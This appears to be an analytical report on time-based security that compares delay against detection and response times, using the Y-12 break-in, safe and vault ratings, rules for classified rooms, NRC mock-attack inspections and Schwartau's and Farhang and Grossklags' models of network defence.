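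*Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades*, by the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight (POGO), reports that Y-12 spent more than $50 million upgrading its security system. The site kept its old sensors and alarm wiring cabinets, which did not work well with the new system. The DOE Office of Inspector General (2015) found that false and nuisance alarms had increased significantly.

### What the ratings had measured

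Before the break-in, senior NNSA officials regarded Y-12 as one of their best sites. The committee's chairman said he had heard of a 96 percent security rating, but Friedman could not confirm the number.

The good opinion came largely from the companies themselves. They assessed their own performance, the local federal office used those assessments in its quarterly reports, and NNSA based its ratings of the companies on those reports. One federal official told the inspector general's staff that he had been instructed to check whether the companies accomplished the mission, not to evaluate how they did it. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, noted in 2014 that DOE and NNSA later counted some of Y-12's security reforms from those years among the causes of the breach.

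In May 2012 an outside DOE team judged that the site's systems gave a high probability of detecting intruders. The inspector general did not dispute this, but pointed out that the team had reviewed only the alarm system. In the formula's terms, the team had measured P_S and perhaps P_T, but a reader could easily mistake the result for P_D.

At Y-12, one company maintained the sensors and cameras and another employed the people who judged the alarms, so neither was responsible for detection as a whole. Managers received a daily list of defective equipment, but nobody worked out the combined effect of the faults. The managers classed cameras as "security significant", which allowed repairs to wait. Pantex, a similar site in Texas, classed them as critical, and DOE required work on critical equipment to start within 24 hours. After the break-in, inspectors found that one of two failed cameras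 at Y-12 had needed a day's repair and the other had a tripped circuit breaker.

Staff tested whether a device was sending a signal but not whether all its functions worked. One function, which the inspector general did not name, was out of order on the night of the break-in. Had it worked, it would probably have revealed the activists as soon as they entered the fenced zone. Nobody could say how long it had been out.

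Drills had the opposite weakness, because the guards could know what was coming. The guards ran checks weekly, and Thomas D'Agostino, the head of NNSA, told the committee that the challenge was to test real conditions rather than a contractor who was ready and waiting. In 2004 the inspector general had found that two guards saw the scenarios for a mock attack beforehand. The DOE Office of Inspector General later reported that, during the inspection that followed the break-in, an inspector found a guard knowledge test in a patrol vehicle the day before officers were due to take it.

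DOE's independent inspectors carried out a deeper examination in 2008, testing the whole system at Y-12, including the guards in mock combat, and found serious problems. NNSA made corrections in 2009, and D'Agostino said his staff had confirmed that every finding was closed, including those about cameras. Glenn Podonsky, who ran the inspections, believed that the improvements decayed in 2010 and 2011. A certificate issued in 2009 might therefore have been accurate at the time but wrong two years later, with no change to the fences or the building.

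A camera had not worked for six months, false alarms were very frequent, and guards were used to unannounced workmen. These weaknesses were present on other nights too, so luck is a poor explanation for the activists' success. A single break-in can't establish the probability of stopping an intruder, though, because even a site that stops 96 intrusions in 100 would sometimes fail.

### The National Academies' objection

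A year before the break-in, a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, published a study of risk calculation at these sites that Congress had requested. NNSA wanted to know whether probabilistic methods could help it decide how to spend its security budget. The National Research Council's *Understanding and Managing Risk in Security Systems for the DOE Nuclear Weapons Complex* (2011) advised against using more quantitative or more precise risk assessment for this purpose, mainly because no comprehensive analytical basis exists for defining the strategies a malicious and creative attacker might use, or for assigning them probabilities. It recommended structured ways of thinking about security risk instead. The full report is exempt from public release, so outsiders can read only an abridged version.

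The objection is based on the difference between accidents and attacks. Engineers can count how often a type of valve sticks and expect next year's valves to stick about as often. An attacker reads the same statistics and chooses whatever the defender has rated unlikely. Brian Snow, a former technical director at the US National Security Agency who contributed to the study, discussed it on a podcast. *Nuclear weapons security and infosec*, by the podcast's hosts, Gray and Boileau, summarizes the study as finding that probabilistic risk assessment is unsuited to malicious environments.

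A defender of Sandia's path analysis can answer much of this. The analyst calculates the probability of interruption by assuming that an attack is under way and that the attacker has picked the weakest route, so he never has to estimate how likely each strategy is. The committee's point still holds for listing the strategies, which the analyst must do himself. Sandia's instructors themselves warn that their software cannot find a path the analyst left out.

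Cutting through the fences was an obvious route into Y-12 and must be the first one on any diagram of the site. The analysis would have gone wrong in its inputs, because anyone who based the detection figures on the site's reputation or the May 2012 review would have calculated a probability of interruption close to 1.

Two other criticisms by the National Academies committee fit the break-in better. They concern how security measures depend on one another and whether the attack scenarios that NNSA used to design and test its defences were adequate. At Y-12 the sensors were useless without the cameras, which were useless without an attentive officer. Zak thinks that preparing for a massive terrorist assault after 2001 left gaps against other kinds of intruder. Guards who expected commandos heard three people with hammers and assumed they were workmen. The structured thinking the committee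 recommended could have caught that in advance, if someone had asked the night-shift officers what they would assume on hearing a noise at the wall.

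## Safes, alarmed rooms and mock attacks: certificates based on time

Y-12's good ratings rested largely on its own contractors' assessments. Examiners elsewhere are stricter. They attack a safe for a set time, limit how long guards may take to reach an alarmed room, or send a mock assault team against a nuclear plant. Of these, only the mock assault tests delay, detection and response together.

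### Tools on the safe

Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a US testing company, rates safes by having its engineers attack them. A safe earns the TL-15 rating (TL stands for "tool") if it resists two testers for 15 minutes. They may use hammers of up to eight pounds, pry bars of up to five feet, chisels, picks, electric drills and grinding points, according to *A TL Rated Safe Guide*, published by the manufacturer American Security Safes. The attack succeeds if they open the door or cut a hole of six square inches through the door or front face. A round hole of that size is 2¾ inches across, too small for most people's hands. The TL-30 test lasts 30 minutes and also allows abrasive cutting wheels and power saws.

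The clock runs only while a tool is touching the safe. The retailer Safe and Vault Store says that burglars also stop, change tools and react to noises, so a real break-in takes much longer. This makes the rating a cautious estimate for a defender. Burglars with the same tools as UL's engineers and no more skill should need at least 15 minutes.

The rating applies only to the sides that UL attacked. The tests for TL-15 and TL-30 cover the door and front face, and the suffix X6 marks a safe that the testers also attacked on the body (UL, 2009). A TL-30 rating therefore gives the analyst no delay time for a burglar who tips the safe over and cuts through its back. The walls of a TL-15 safe must be equivalent to one inch of steel, according to Safe and Vault Store's *Burglary Ratings*, so the back will delay a burglar for a while, but the rating doesn't show how long. The safe must also weigh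 at least 750 pounds or come with instructions for anchoring it, since a thief who can carry it away has unlimited time to open it.

UL's TRTL safes resist cutting torches as well as tools, and its TXTL safes also resist explosives. The British standard LPS 1175, which covers doors, fences and cages as well as strong cabinets, bases its ratings on both the tools and the number of attackers. Under the current version, a product rated C5 held for five minutes against the tools and number of attackers listed under category C, so the five minutes do not apply to an attacker from category F.

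The European safe standard, EN 1143-1, covers safes, cash machines and strongrooms, and Malaysia has adopted it as Standards Malaysia's *Secure storage units* (2014). Its grades use "resistance units" instead of minutes. Testers multiply the working time by a weight for the tool, so a minute with a powerful tool adds more units than a minute with a crowbar, and then add a fixed number of units for each tool they needed. This is a fair way to rank safes for an insurer. But an analyst can't compare 50 resistance units with a guard force that arrives in ten minutes without first deciding which tool the burglar will bring and converting the units back into time.

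### Five minutes or fifteen

A safe rating gives the delay but does not cover detection or response. US rules for rooms that hold classified papers limit the response time, but their construction requirements specify little about how many minutes the room must delay an intruder.

The response time limit depends on how staff store the papers. In closed storage, they lock the papers in approved containers before leaving. In open storage, they may leave them on desks and shelves in the locked room. The usual summary is five minutes for open storage and fifteen for closed, but *§ 2001.43 Storage* in the eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations, has more cases.

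| What the room holds | Latest arrival after the alarm | Permitted instead of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Top Secret, in an approved container | 15 minutes | An inspection every two hours, or a high-grade lock in a well-protected area |
| Top Secret, open, with security in depth | 15 minutes | Nothing |
| Top Secret, open, without security in depth | 5 minutes | Nothing |
| Secret, open | 30 minutes | An inspection every four hours |

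Security in depth means further layers of protection around the room, such as a fenced and guarded site. Allowing ten extra minutes makes sense if those layers detect intruders before they reach the room. A Defense Department rule printed in the Federal Register (1995) already required a 15-minute response.

The same limits apply in the United States to SCIFs, the rooms used for the most sensitive intelligence material. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) sets these limits. It belongs to a family of rules that *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes applying in part to AI facilities.

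The allowance runs from when the alarm sounds until someone arrives. It includes the operator's check but not the time it then takes to stop the burglar, which may be a while.

### A safe inside an alarmed room

When a rated safe is in an alarmed room, there are figures for both the delay and the time for detection plus response. The table assumes that the alarm sounds when the burglar starts on the safe and that he keeps his tools on it continuously. The table is an illustration, because government rooms use containers approved by the General Services Administration (GSA), not UL-rated safes.

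| Guards arrive within | TL-15 safe | TL-30 safe |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 10 minutes to spare | 25 minutes to spare |
| 15 minutes | No margin | 15 minutes to spare |
| 30 minutes | 15 minutes late | No margin |

Inspections are much less reliable than alarms for detecting a burglar. If an inspector checks every two hours and a burglar starts at a random moment, the chance that she comes during his 30 minutes on a TL-30 safe is one in four. With checks every four hours, it is one in eight. A burglar who has watched the building will start as soon as she leaves, and then the chance is zero. STIG Viewer's *Information Security (INFOSEC)* (2026), a copy of a Defense Department checklist, allows random checks no more than four hours apart in rooms with secret networks, if a valid risk assessment supports them. With random checks, the burglar can't be sure of avoiding the inspector, but he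 probably still will.

The rules for SCIFs abroad come closest to the full inequality. In countries with a lower technical threat, an open-storage room must have walls that resist forced entry for five minutes and guards who arrive within five. For closed storage, the walls must also hold for five minutes, but the guards may take fifteen, so the container has to provide the remaining delay. GSA's specification for a Class 5 container requires ten minutes' resistance to forced entry, which brings the total to exactly fifteen, though this may be a coincidence.

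Either way there is no margin, so the outcome depends on when the alarm sounds. A motion sensor inside the room reacts only after the burglar has broken through the wall, when the wall's five minutes of delay have already passed. In open storage he can pick up the papers at once. In closed storage a Class 5 container delays him another ten minutes, but the guards may need fifteen. A Class 6 container, which GSA also approves, has no forced-entry requirement. The specification partly covers this gap for open storage abroad, where cleared Americans should be in the building or the room around the clock and may hear someone breaking the wall.

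The *Secure Storage SMS Checklist*, a military checklist from Barton Community College, requires inspectors to determine whether the walls of Risk Level 3 stores withstand unlimited hand tools for at least as long as the response takes. At Risk Level 1, inspectors check only for materials such as half-inch plywood.

### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tests guards and barriers together. In a force-on-force exercise, a plant's guards defend it against a team that simulates an attack with the numbers, equipment and tactics of the design basis threat. The attackers aim at a "target set", the smallest combination of equipment or operator actions whose loss would probably seriously damage the reactor core or the spent fuel. The guards must stop the attackers before they simulate destroying a complete set.

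NRC inspectors then rate the exercise effective, ineffective or indeterminate. An ineffective result counts as a deficiency, and the NRC grades its significance. The inspectors also check that the plant has recorded any weaknesses for correction.

Earlier test results help explain why Congress passed a 2005 law requiring these inspections every three years. Lyman (2026) reports in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* that the NRC had tested 57 of the 68 operating plants by 1998, and that 27 of them had failed to stop the attackers from causing a simulated meltdown, even though the owners had strengthened security before the tests. Lyman, who directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, puts the failure rate in recent years at five to ten percent of plants a year.

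The NRC carried out 18 force-on-force inspections with 33 exercises in 2025, and cancelled three more, according to its *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*. The agency rated 30 exercises effective, one marginal and two ineffective.

Who designs a mock attack matters as much as the score. In the 1990s the NRC supplied the attackers, hired former special forces soldiers as advisers and chose the scenarios. The industry proposed that plants run their own exercises while the NRC watched. Captain David Orrik, who led the NRC's tests, dismissed this as rubber-stamping. Lyman reports that in April 2026 the commissioners decided to adopt such a scheme by 2028, an option their staff had not presented.

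The NRC describes the changes more mildly. It says plants will contribute more to developing scenarios while it keeps the right to review and approve them, which should save planning effort. Its staff are also introducing a scoring method, announced in a paper on reducing unnecessary burden, that limits how complex a scenario may be. The limit could make exercises at different plants easier to compare, but passing would prove less because real attackers face no such limit.

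### Holding out for eight hours

NRC staff also use a "reasonable assurance of protection time" of eight hours, during which a plant should be able to defend itself against the design basis threat without outside help. They justify the figure by the plant's existing layers of protection, the attackers' declining strength over time, and the outside help that should be available after eight hours. The figure is based on these judgements, not on timed attacks. Yadav, Christian and colleagues describe the revised guidance based on the eight-hour figure as a move away from prescriptive rules.

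A plant can apply for a shorter period, called a security bounding time, if it can show that police or recalled staff would arrive sooner. If police could reach a remote plant in force and clear it within three hours, for example, the plant's guards would have to hold out for three hours instead of eight. In the inequality, the bounding time is a limit on the outside response, and the plant's own defences have to delay attackers for longer than that. The NRC's staff worked out the bounding time while deciding how much credit to give plants for having portable pumps and generators, which operators could bring in once attackers can no longer interfere.

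The NRC measures response time from the recognition of an attack, while the rule for classified rooms measures it from the alarm. At Y-12 the two methods would have given opposite results. The patrol officer arrived 20 minutes after the alarm, which would break a 15-minute limit, but help reached him within five minutes of his recognising the intruders. An examiner who certified only the second figure would have missed the 20-minute delay.

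### Points for months of work

Computer products such as smart cards and firewalls can also be certified, under an international standard called Common Criteria. An independent laboratory looks for ways to break the product and scores how hard each one is, and a national authority certifies the result. In version 3.1 of the evaluation method, which laboratories used for years, each attack gets points for five factors.

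| Factor | Fewest points | Examples in between | Most points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day: 0 | Up to a month: 4; up to six months: 17 | Over six months: 19 |
| Expertise | Layman: 0 | Proficient: 3; expert: 6 | Experts in several fields: 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Restricted: 3; sensitive: 7 | Critical: 11 |
| Access to the product | Unlimited: 0 | Easy: 1; moderate: 4 | Difficult: 10 |
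| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Specialised: 4; custom-built: 7 | Several custom-built kinds: 9 |

A product resists attackers of "basic" potential if the easiest attack on it scores at least 10 points. The thresholds for "enhanced-basic", "moderate" and "high" are 14, 20 and 25.

Time is therefore only one part of the score, and expertise, information and equipment can substitute for it. A proficient attacker who needs six months with ordinary equipment and public information scores 3 + 17 = 20. An expert who needs one month, restricted documents and a custom-built device scores 6 + 4 + 3 + 7 = 20. The product gets the same rating in both cases, although one attack takes six times as long.

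The larger difficulty for a timeline is that elapsed time includes finding the flaw and developing the attack. An attacker can buy a copy of the product and do that work at home, where the defender has no sensor. If he spends six months on it and then breaks into the real system in two seconds, the delay after the first possible alarm is two seconds. The 17 points help in judging how many people could mount the attack, but they add nothing to P. European smart card evaluators score finding an attack separately from carrying it out, and the second score is closer to what a timeline needs.

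### Fifty-nine successes in a row

Suppose a site stops every mock attack in a series of n. If its true chance of stopping one were R, the chance of such a perfect run would be Rⁿ. The examiner can claim a reliability of at least R with 95 percent confidence when Rⁿ is 0.05 or less. For R = 0.95:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4

The examiner therefore needs 59 straight successes. One failure raises the required number of trials to 93. A claim of 99 percent requires 299 straight successes.

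A good site will often fail this test, because one that stops 99 percent of attacks has only a 55 percent chance of stopping 59 in a row.

Alarm engineers can get this kind of proof because a tester can walk past a sensor fifty times in an afternoon. The US government's Unified Facilities Guide Specifications require a detection probability above 90 percent with 95 percent confidence, which they equate to 49 detections in 50 tests or 98 in 100. The 100-test version is stricter, since 98 out of 100 supports a claim of about 94 percent and 49 out of 50 supports about 91 percent. In 100 tests, 96 detections would be enough to meet the 90 percent requirement. The sensors must also detect an intruder as small as 45 kilograms and 1.5 metres tall, so the tests should use a small person.

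Mock assaults are far too rare for this. A plant normally gets two exercises in three years, so it would need 88 years to complete 59. On the statistics alone, two successes support only a claim that the guards would win more than 22 percent of the time. Even if all 33 exercises in 2025 had tested one plant, the 30 effective results would support a figure of only 78 percent. Inspectors judge a plant on much more than two exercises, but a certificate that put a probability on the outcome would need another kind of evidence.

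A cluster's owner could test detection and response more cheaply by staging a harmless mock theft every week without warning the staff. Completing 59 drills would take 59 weeks, and the network would probably change a good deal in that time.

The calculation also assumes that every trial is an independent draw from the same pool of attacks. This is roughly true of a guard who is sometimes alert and sometimes sleepy, but not of software. An attack that fails once against software will usually fail the same way 59 times, so the examiner learns nothing from the repeats. The uncertainty is whether a different attack would work. If the examiner spreads 60 trials over 20 methods and the site stops them all, each method has had three trials, which support a claim of only 37 percent reliability against that method. The attacker needs one method that works, and the examiner may not have tried it.

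UL's engineers partly avoid this problem because they look for the quickest way in rather than repeating an average one. Their result depends on their ingenuity and the tools they use, so the certificate should list the tools.

### How long a certificate lasts

A certificate describes a site on the day of the test. The NNSA's 2009 corrections at Y-12 had decayed within two years, less than the three years between NRC mock attacks. Sandia's course recommends repeating the whole evaluation every year or at another regular interval.

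Some parts need attention more often. STIG Viewer's *Vault/Secure Room Storage Standards* (2025) warns that without periodic tests, a sensor can fail unnoticed and a break-in can then go undetected. Staff must change the combination of a lock on classified material when someone who knows it no longer needs access, or when an outsider may have learned it. A similar rule for a cluster would require a new test when an administrator leaves or the network changes, as well as at regular intervals.

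Two secure rooms can both hold valid accreditation even though their builders followed different rules. Officials must accredit a SCIF before anyone uses it, but *ICD 705*, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's 2010 directive, let agencies keep using older rooms that met the earlier requirements. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center also warns that prefabricated rooms advertised as meeting the standard may not pass, so the accrediting official has to judge the actual room.

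The tool lists behind safe ratings also go out of date. The current edition of UL's *Burglary-Resistant Safes* dates from 2011 and was reaffirmed in 2020, and burglars can buy tools that have gone on sale since. Common Criteria certificates normally expire after five years and cover one version of a product. If the maker changes the product, the certifying authority decides whether the change is small enough to extend the certificate or whether the laboratory must evaluate the product again. Software makers issue security fixes far more often than this process was designed to handle, so a customer may have to choose between the certified version and the fixed one.

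The NRC sends Congress a public report and a restricted one, and it withholds the details of serious findings from the public so that attackers cannot use them. Outsiders can learn that two exercises in 2025 were ineffective, but not which plants failed, how far the mock attackers got or how long they took.

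## A jewelry store and a hijacked airliner: time-based security for networks

A TL-15 safe has a rating in minutes, but a firewall, the filter between a network and the outside world, has none. A network's defender therefore lacks the delay figure needed for comparison with detection and response times, so Winn Schwartau devised a method that does without it. He recalls in Times Higher Education that he and a companion worked it out on bar napkins in Warsaw while their Polish hosts were five hours late. His *Time-Based Security Fundamentals* gives the year as 1996.

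### No credit for protection

In an article for IAnewsletter (2001), a US military newsletter on information security, Schwartau lists reasons nobody can know how long a network's defences will hold. Complex software fails in unpredictable ways. The network changes daily, and its administrators don't know every way into it. They install good products incorrectly, or turn off a control for maintenance and forget to turn it back on. New attacks appear every day, and a test of the defences is valid only at the moment it is run. In a later version of the article, Schwartau adds zero-days, attacks on flaws that have no fix yet. He concludes that the defender should set protection time to zero unless a vendor guarantees a figure in writing.

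His model is a jewelry store with a plate glass window. One hammer blow breaks the glass, so the window gives no delay, but the alarm goes off within a second. He then applies the same steps to a network.

| Step | Jewelry store | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the attack | 1 s | 10 s |
| Raise the alarm | 20 s to call the police, 20 s for them to check the call, 20 s to send a car | 2 min to reach the administrator |
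| Get there | 1 to 4 min | 5 min |
| Fix the problem | Not counted | 2 min |
| Schwartau's total | 121 s | 9 min 10 s |

The 121-second total assumes the fastest police car because Schwartau took the point of view of the robbers, who should plan for that case. The owner should plan for the slowest car, which brings the total to 301 seconds. The network figures are optimistic too. Schwartau notes that reaching the administrator can take as long as 64 hours, from 5 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday.

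Exposure time follows from these figures. If the protection holds for a time P and the defender stops the attack at D + R, the intruder works unhindered in between, for D + R − P. With P = 0, this becomes:

E = D + R

Detection and response always take some time, so with P = 0 the test P > D + R always fails. Schwartau replaces this yes-or-no test with the question of how much harm an intruder could do in nine minutes and ten seconds. The owner can use the answer to decide how much to spend on faster detection and response, but an examiner cannot use it to certify that the defender will win.

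Assuming that P is zero is cautious, and for some attacks it is wrong. Schneier (2003), in *The Speed of Security*, quotes figures showing that Slammer, a worm that spread across the internet in January 2003, doubled in size every 8.5 seconds and infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. By the time an administrator following Schwartau's timetable had fixed the first machine, the worm would have infected almost every vulnerable machine. But Microsoft had already issued a patch for the flaw. P was unlimited on a patched machine and close to zero on an unpatched one, so a response that took minutes could not make up for a missing patch.

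Industry opinion at the time also gave prevention more credit than Schwartau did. NSTAC's *Protecting Systems Task Force Report on Enhancing the Nation's Network Security Efforts* (2000) came from a committee of telecommunications and technology companies that advises the US president. Its members looked for the best way to divide effort between preventing intrusions, detecting them, responding to them and limiting the damage, but found none that would suit every network. Among the companies they asked, the most common preference was for more resources for prevention, because they thought it would reduce the work of responding later. Schwartau argues for starting with detection and response because a defender can measure them, but that doesn't make them the better investment.

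### How much leaves in nine minutes

Schwartau leaves his readers to work out the damage for themselves, but for stolen data he does supply a formula. It appears in his slides for Hack in Paris (2015), a security conference:

T = F / BW

The time needed to copy a file out is T = F/BW, where F is the file's size and BW is the bandwidth of the connection. The file is vulnerable if the exposure time is longer than T. An intruder can take no more data than the bandwidth multiplied by the exposure time.

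The slides give figures for a T-1 line, an older type of leased connection that carries about 1.5 megabits a second. If people detect and respond by hand in 527 seconds, an intruder can take about 81 megabytes. An automatic system that reacts in 0.6 seconds would limit the theft to about 92 kilobytes. On a line of one gigabit a second, which Schwartau rounds to 100 megabytes a second, his nine minutes and ten seconds would let an intruder take 55 gigabytes, and a 64-hour wait for the administrator would allow 23 terabytes.

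For a large file on a slow connection, then, P is no longer zero, because the copying itself takes time.

Jewelers can also reduce the loss without changing any of the times. NSTAC mentions that insurers require stores to take jewelry out of the display windows after closing. The robbers still have their two minutes, but less is within reach. A network's owner can similarly keep the most valuable files off the machines an intruder is likely to reach first.

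To shorten the exposure, Schwartau recommends that a company decide in advance what an administrator will do about each kind of alarm and how fast he should do it. The company records this in a "reaction matrix", a table that also shows how fast he does it in practice. These rows come from his sample in IAnewsletter.

| Alarm | Reaction | Target | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three wrong passwords | Disable the account and notify the administrator | 1 s | 0.94 s |
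| Attempt to breach the firewall | Filter out the source | 0.1 s | 2.7 s |
| Attack on several sites | Shut down the network | 3 s | 2 days |

The more disruptive reactions in the sample tend to be slower. Disabling an account inconveniences one person, so a machine can do it without approval. Shutting down the whole network stops the company's business, and an administrator without written authority will look for someone to approve it. Schwartau writes that he has seen companies come to a virtual halt during an attack because they had no policy for responding. To avoid this, management only has to make the decision before the attack.

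### What an average hides

Suppose an attacker needs 24 hours to finish, and the defender takes 8 hours on average to detect an attack and 4 to stop it. The delay exceeds detection plus response (24 > 8 + 4), apparently with 12 hours to spare.

Now suppose that the detection time varies, and that the chance of noticing the attacker in the next hour stays the same however long he has been inside. Detection times then follow an exponential distribution: most are short, but a few are very long. The defender has to detect the attack within 20 hours to leave 4 for the response. With an average of 8 hours, the chance of missing that deadline is:

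P(D > 20) = e^(−20/8) = e^(−2.5) ≈ 0.082

The attacker succeeds about 8 percent of the time. If the attacker could try ten times and the defender learned nothing from the failures, the attacker would have a 57 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

Other patterns of detection have the same average and very different results.

| Detection times, all averaging 8 hours | Attacker's chance of finishing |
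|---|---|
| Always 8 hours | 0 |
| Exponential | 8% |
| 1 hour in nine attacks out of ten, 71 hours in the tenth | 10% |
| At once in six attacks out of ten, 20 hours in the other four | 40% |

Forty percent is the worst case, because if more than 40 percent of attacks lasted 20 hours, the average would exceed 8 hours. An examiner who knows only the average therefore knows only that the attacker's chance is between 0 and 40 percent.

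If detection times are exponentially distributed, the defender could lower the attacker's chance of success to 1 percent by raising the delay from 24 hours to about 41, or by cutting the average detection time from 8 hours to 4.3. An instant response would only lower that chance to 5 percent. The inequality becomes safe to use if the analyst enters a detection time that the defender nearly always beats, as Sandia's instructors do with the guards' response time. Here the defender detects 99 percent of attacks within 37 hours. The 24-hour delay is less than 37 hours plus the 4-hour response, so the defence fails the test, though it passes easily when the analyst enters the 8-hour average.

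*Measure Your Security*, an excerpt from Schwartau's later book, advises buyers to ask vendors for a product's minimum, average and maximum detection times, and for its rates of false alarms and missed attacks. The simple formula does not include these extra figures.

### Detection by the clock and detection at a fence

Sandia's path calculation can reproduce the exponential result. With the attack divided into one-hour steps, the chance of detection in each step is 1 − e^(−1/8), or 0.1175. An alarm must come by the end of hour 20 to be useful, so the probability of interruption is 1 − (1 − 0.1175)²⁰, or about 0.92. The attacker has the same 8 percent chance of avoiding interruption as before.

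The two methods still make different assumptions about why an alarm goes off. At Sandia's fence, the intruder sets off the sensor by climbing, and he sets off no more alarms if he then sits still. With exponential detection, he risks discovery just by being there, as he would if staff searched the logs at random times. In the example above, an intruder who did nothing for a week would have less than one chance in a billion of staying undiscovered. The hackers in the US government's personnel office stayed for more than a year, so a constant hourly chance of detection is a poor model of a patient intruder.

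A clever attacker facing sensors that react to his actions can take months over the early steps and hurry at the end, like the well-informed saboteur at the pump. If he faces a search that continues whatever he does, waiting is dangerous and he should work quickly throughout. Most networks have both kinds of detection. Wrong passwords and attempts on the firewall set off alarms, while a weekly log review happens regardless of what the intruder does. An analyst who describes both with one average detection time will overestimate the risk to an idle intruder and may underestimate the risk to a busy one.

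### Landing before the air force's day began

On 17 February 2014, the co-pilot of an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa to Rome told ground control that he had hijacked his own plane and was taking it to Geneva. It landed at 6:02 a.m. The Swiss Air Force sent no escort because it did not operate before 8 a.m. on weekdays, during lunch breaks or at weekends. *When to Invest in Security?* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) opens with this case to show how delay, detection and response times interact.

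They count the time the co-pilot needed to take the plane and reach Geneva as protection time. Detection time was short because he announced the hijacking himself. The response could not begin until almost two hours after he landed, so better detection would not have helped.

The case also shows that response time depends on when the alarm comes. Suppose an administrator works from nine to five on weekdays and responds immediately to any alarm during those hours. An alarm at a random time waits about 15 hours on average, but an intruder who starts at five on Friday has 64 hours before she responds.

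To find realistic values, Farhang and Grossklags used the VERIS Community Database, a public collection of 5,856 security incident reports. Of these, 1,795 involved hacking or malicious software, and only 150 of those included an exact time from the first compromise to its discovery. These times averaged 198 days and ranged from 10 hours to six years.

Discovery times vary more than in the exponential example. If discovery times averaging 198 days were exponential, about 10 percent of breaches would be discovered within 20 days, but 23 percent of those in the database were. Since the average is the same, the rest must include some that took very long to discover, which gave the attacker more time to succeed.

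There is much less data on protection time. Only five reports gave an exact time between the first compromise and the removal of data, and four of these also gave an exact discovery time.

| Date of the breach | Data left after | Discovery came after |
|---|---|---|
| July 2011 | 7 days | 10 days |
| July 2013 | 2 days | 15 days |
| November 2013 | 2 weeks | 1 month |
| April 2015 | 2 months | 1 year |

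In all four cases the data was gone before anyone noticed, so even an instant response would have been too late. Farhang and Grossklags treat the time until the data left as a rough measure of protection time. This probably overstates protection time, because an undetected attacker has no reason to hurry, and the intruder who took two months in 2015 may have needed only an afternoon.

Response times are hard to extract from the database. It defines time to containment as starting at the first compromise, so this should never be shorter than time to discovery. Yet one report lists two years to discovery and one month to containment. Farhang and Grossklags suspect that many people entered the time their organization spent on recovery. If so, the average containment time of 10 days across 58 reports is closer to response time. They consider the data insufficient for firm conclusions and call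 the lack of timing records a significant omission.

### A game of attacks and checks

Farhang and Grossklags then built a game in which an attacker and a defender compete for control of a computer system. It extends FlipIt, an earlier game in which two players secretly take a resource from each other. The attacker starts an attack every t_A units of time, and each attack takes a protection time p to succeed. The defender checks the system every t_D units of time. If a check comes after an attack has succeeded, the defender needs a time d to recognize the compromise and a time r to restore a safe state. Each player knows these values but not when the other will move next.

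Each player wants to control the system for as much of the time as possible, at little cost:

Defender's payoff = τ − c_D/δ − c_k/t_D

Attacker's payoff = (1 − τ) − c_A/t_A

Here τ is the share of the time the defender controls the system, and δ is the average time between restorations. Each restoration costs c_D, each check costs c_k and each attack costs c_A, all in the same units as time. If the unit is a day, c_k = 5 means a check costs the defender as much as losing control of the system for five days.

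The value of τ depends on how often the defender checks compared with how often the attacker attacks. Farhang and Grossklags distinguish six cases, of which the two extremes are the easiest to follow. If the defender checks often enough to find and repair each compromise before the next attack begins, then:

τ = 1 − (t_D/2 + d + r) / t_A

After a successful attack, the intruder holds the system until the next check, which is half a checking interval away on average, and then for another d + r. The protection time p does not affect this total, because it only delays the takeover.

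If the defender checks so rarely that the attacker always retakes the system well before the next check, then:

τ = (t_A/2 + p) / t_D

After each restoration, the defender keeps the system for an average of half an attack interval before the next attack starts, plus the time p that the attack takes. This total doesn't depend on d or r. The table applies both formulas to an attack every 60 days, with p = 3 days, d = 10 days and r = 1 day.

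| Change | Defender's share, checking every 24 days | Defender's share, checking every 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 37% |
| Recognize a compromise 5 days sooner | 70% | 37% |
| Make each attack take 5 days longer | 62% | 42% |

Schwartau's advice to invest in faster detection and response therefore applies only to defenders who check regularly, and those who rarely check should invest in protection.

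The game also gives a best interval between checks. Longer intervals save on checks but lengthen the intruder's average stay. When attacks are infrequent enough, the two effects balance at:

t_D = √(2 · c_k · t_A)

If a check costs 5 and attacks come every 60 days, the best interval between checks is √600, or about 24.5 days. Four times as many attacks would justify only twice as many checks, as long as the formula still applies.

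For frequent attacks, the paper's results are less convincing. In their numerical example, Farhang and Grossklags find an equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player gains by moving alone. The attacker attacks every 14.9 units of time and the defender checks every 28.9, with c_k = 5 and c_D = 10. By their formulas, the defender then controls the system 36 percent of the time but incurs costs of 0.52, for a payoff of about −0.16. A defender who never checked would lose the system for good but incur no costs, for a payoff of zero. Their proof assumes that the defender's payoff always falls as checks become very rare, but with these costs it rises. The example is therefore not an equilibrium if the defender can give up. In practice, a defender in that position should look for less costly checks.

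A larger limitation is that the defender in this game cannot detect an attack in progress. Every attack that the defender detects has already succeeded, so P > D + R can never hold, and the players compete over how long the intruder stays. The game suits a web server that criminals use to send spam, because the owner gains from every day of regained control, but not a secret file, which an intruder needs to copy only once.

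### Attacks that nobody noticed

Figures for detection time, including the 198-day average, count only attacks that someone detected. They omit the intruders who matter most, those who are never found. Farhang and Grossklags exclude this possibility from their game and leave it for later work. They also report a study by the security company Damballa of 200,000 malware samples. A leading antivirus program missed almost half of them on the day they arrived and still missed 15 percent after 180 days. The average detection time for those samples cannot be calculated until the program has detected all of them.

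The best reply is to stage attacks whose starting times are known. Schwartau describes a procedure in which the tester puts harmless "hostile" code into the network, starts a clock, and stops it when the security product raises the alarm. He recommends testing on the live network and timing the people as well as the products. At one financial firm, he found that traffic collisions on an overloaded network had kept some security products from working properly, which a bench test would not have shown.

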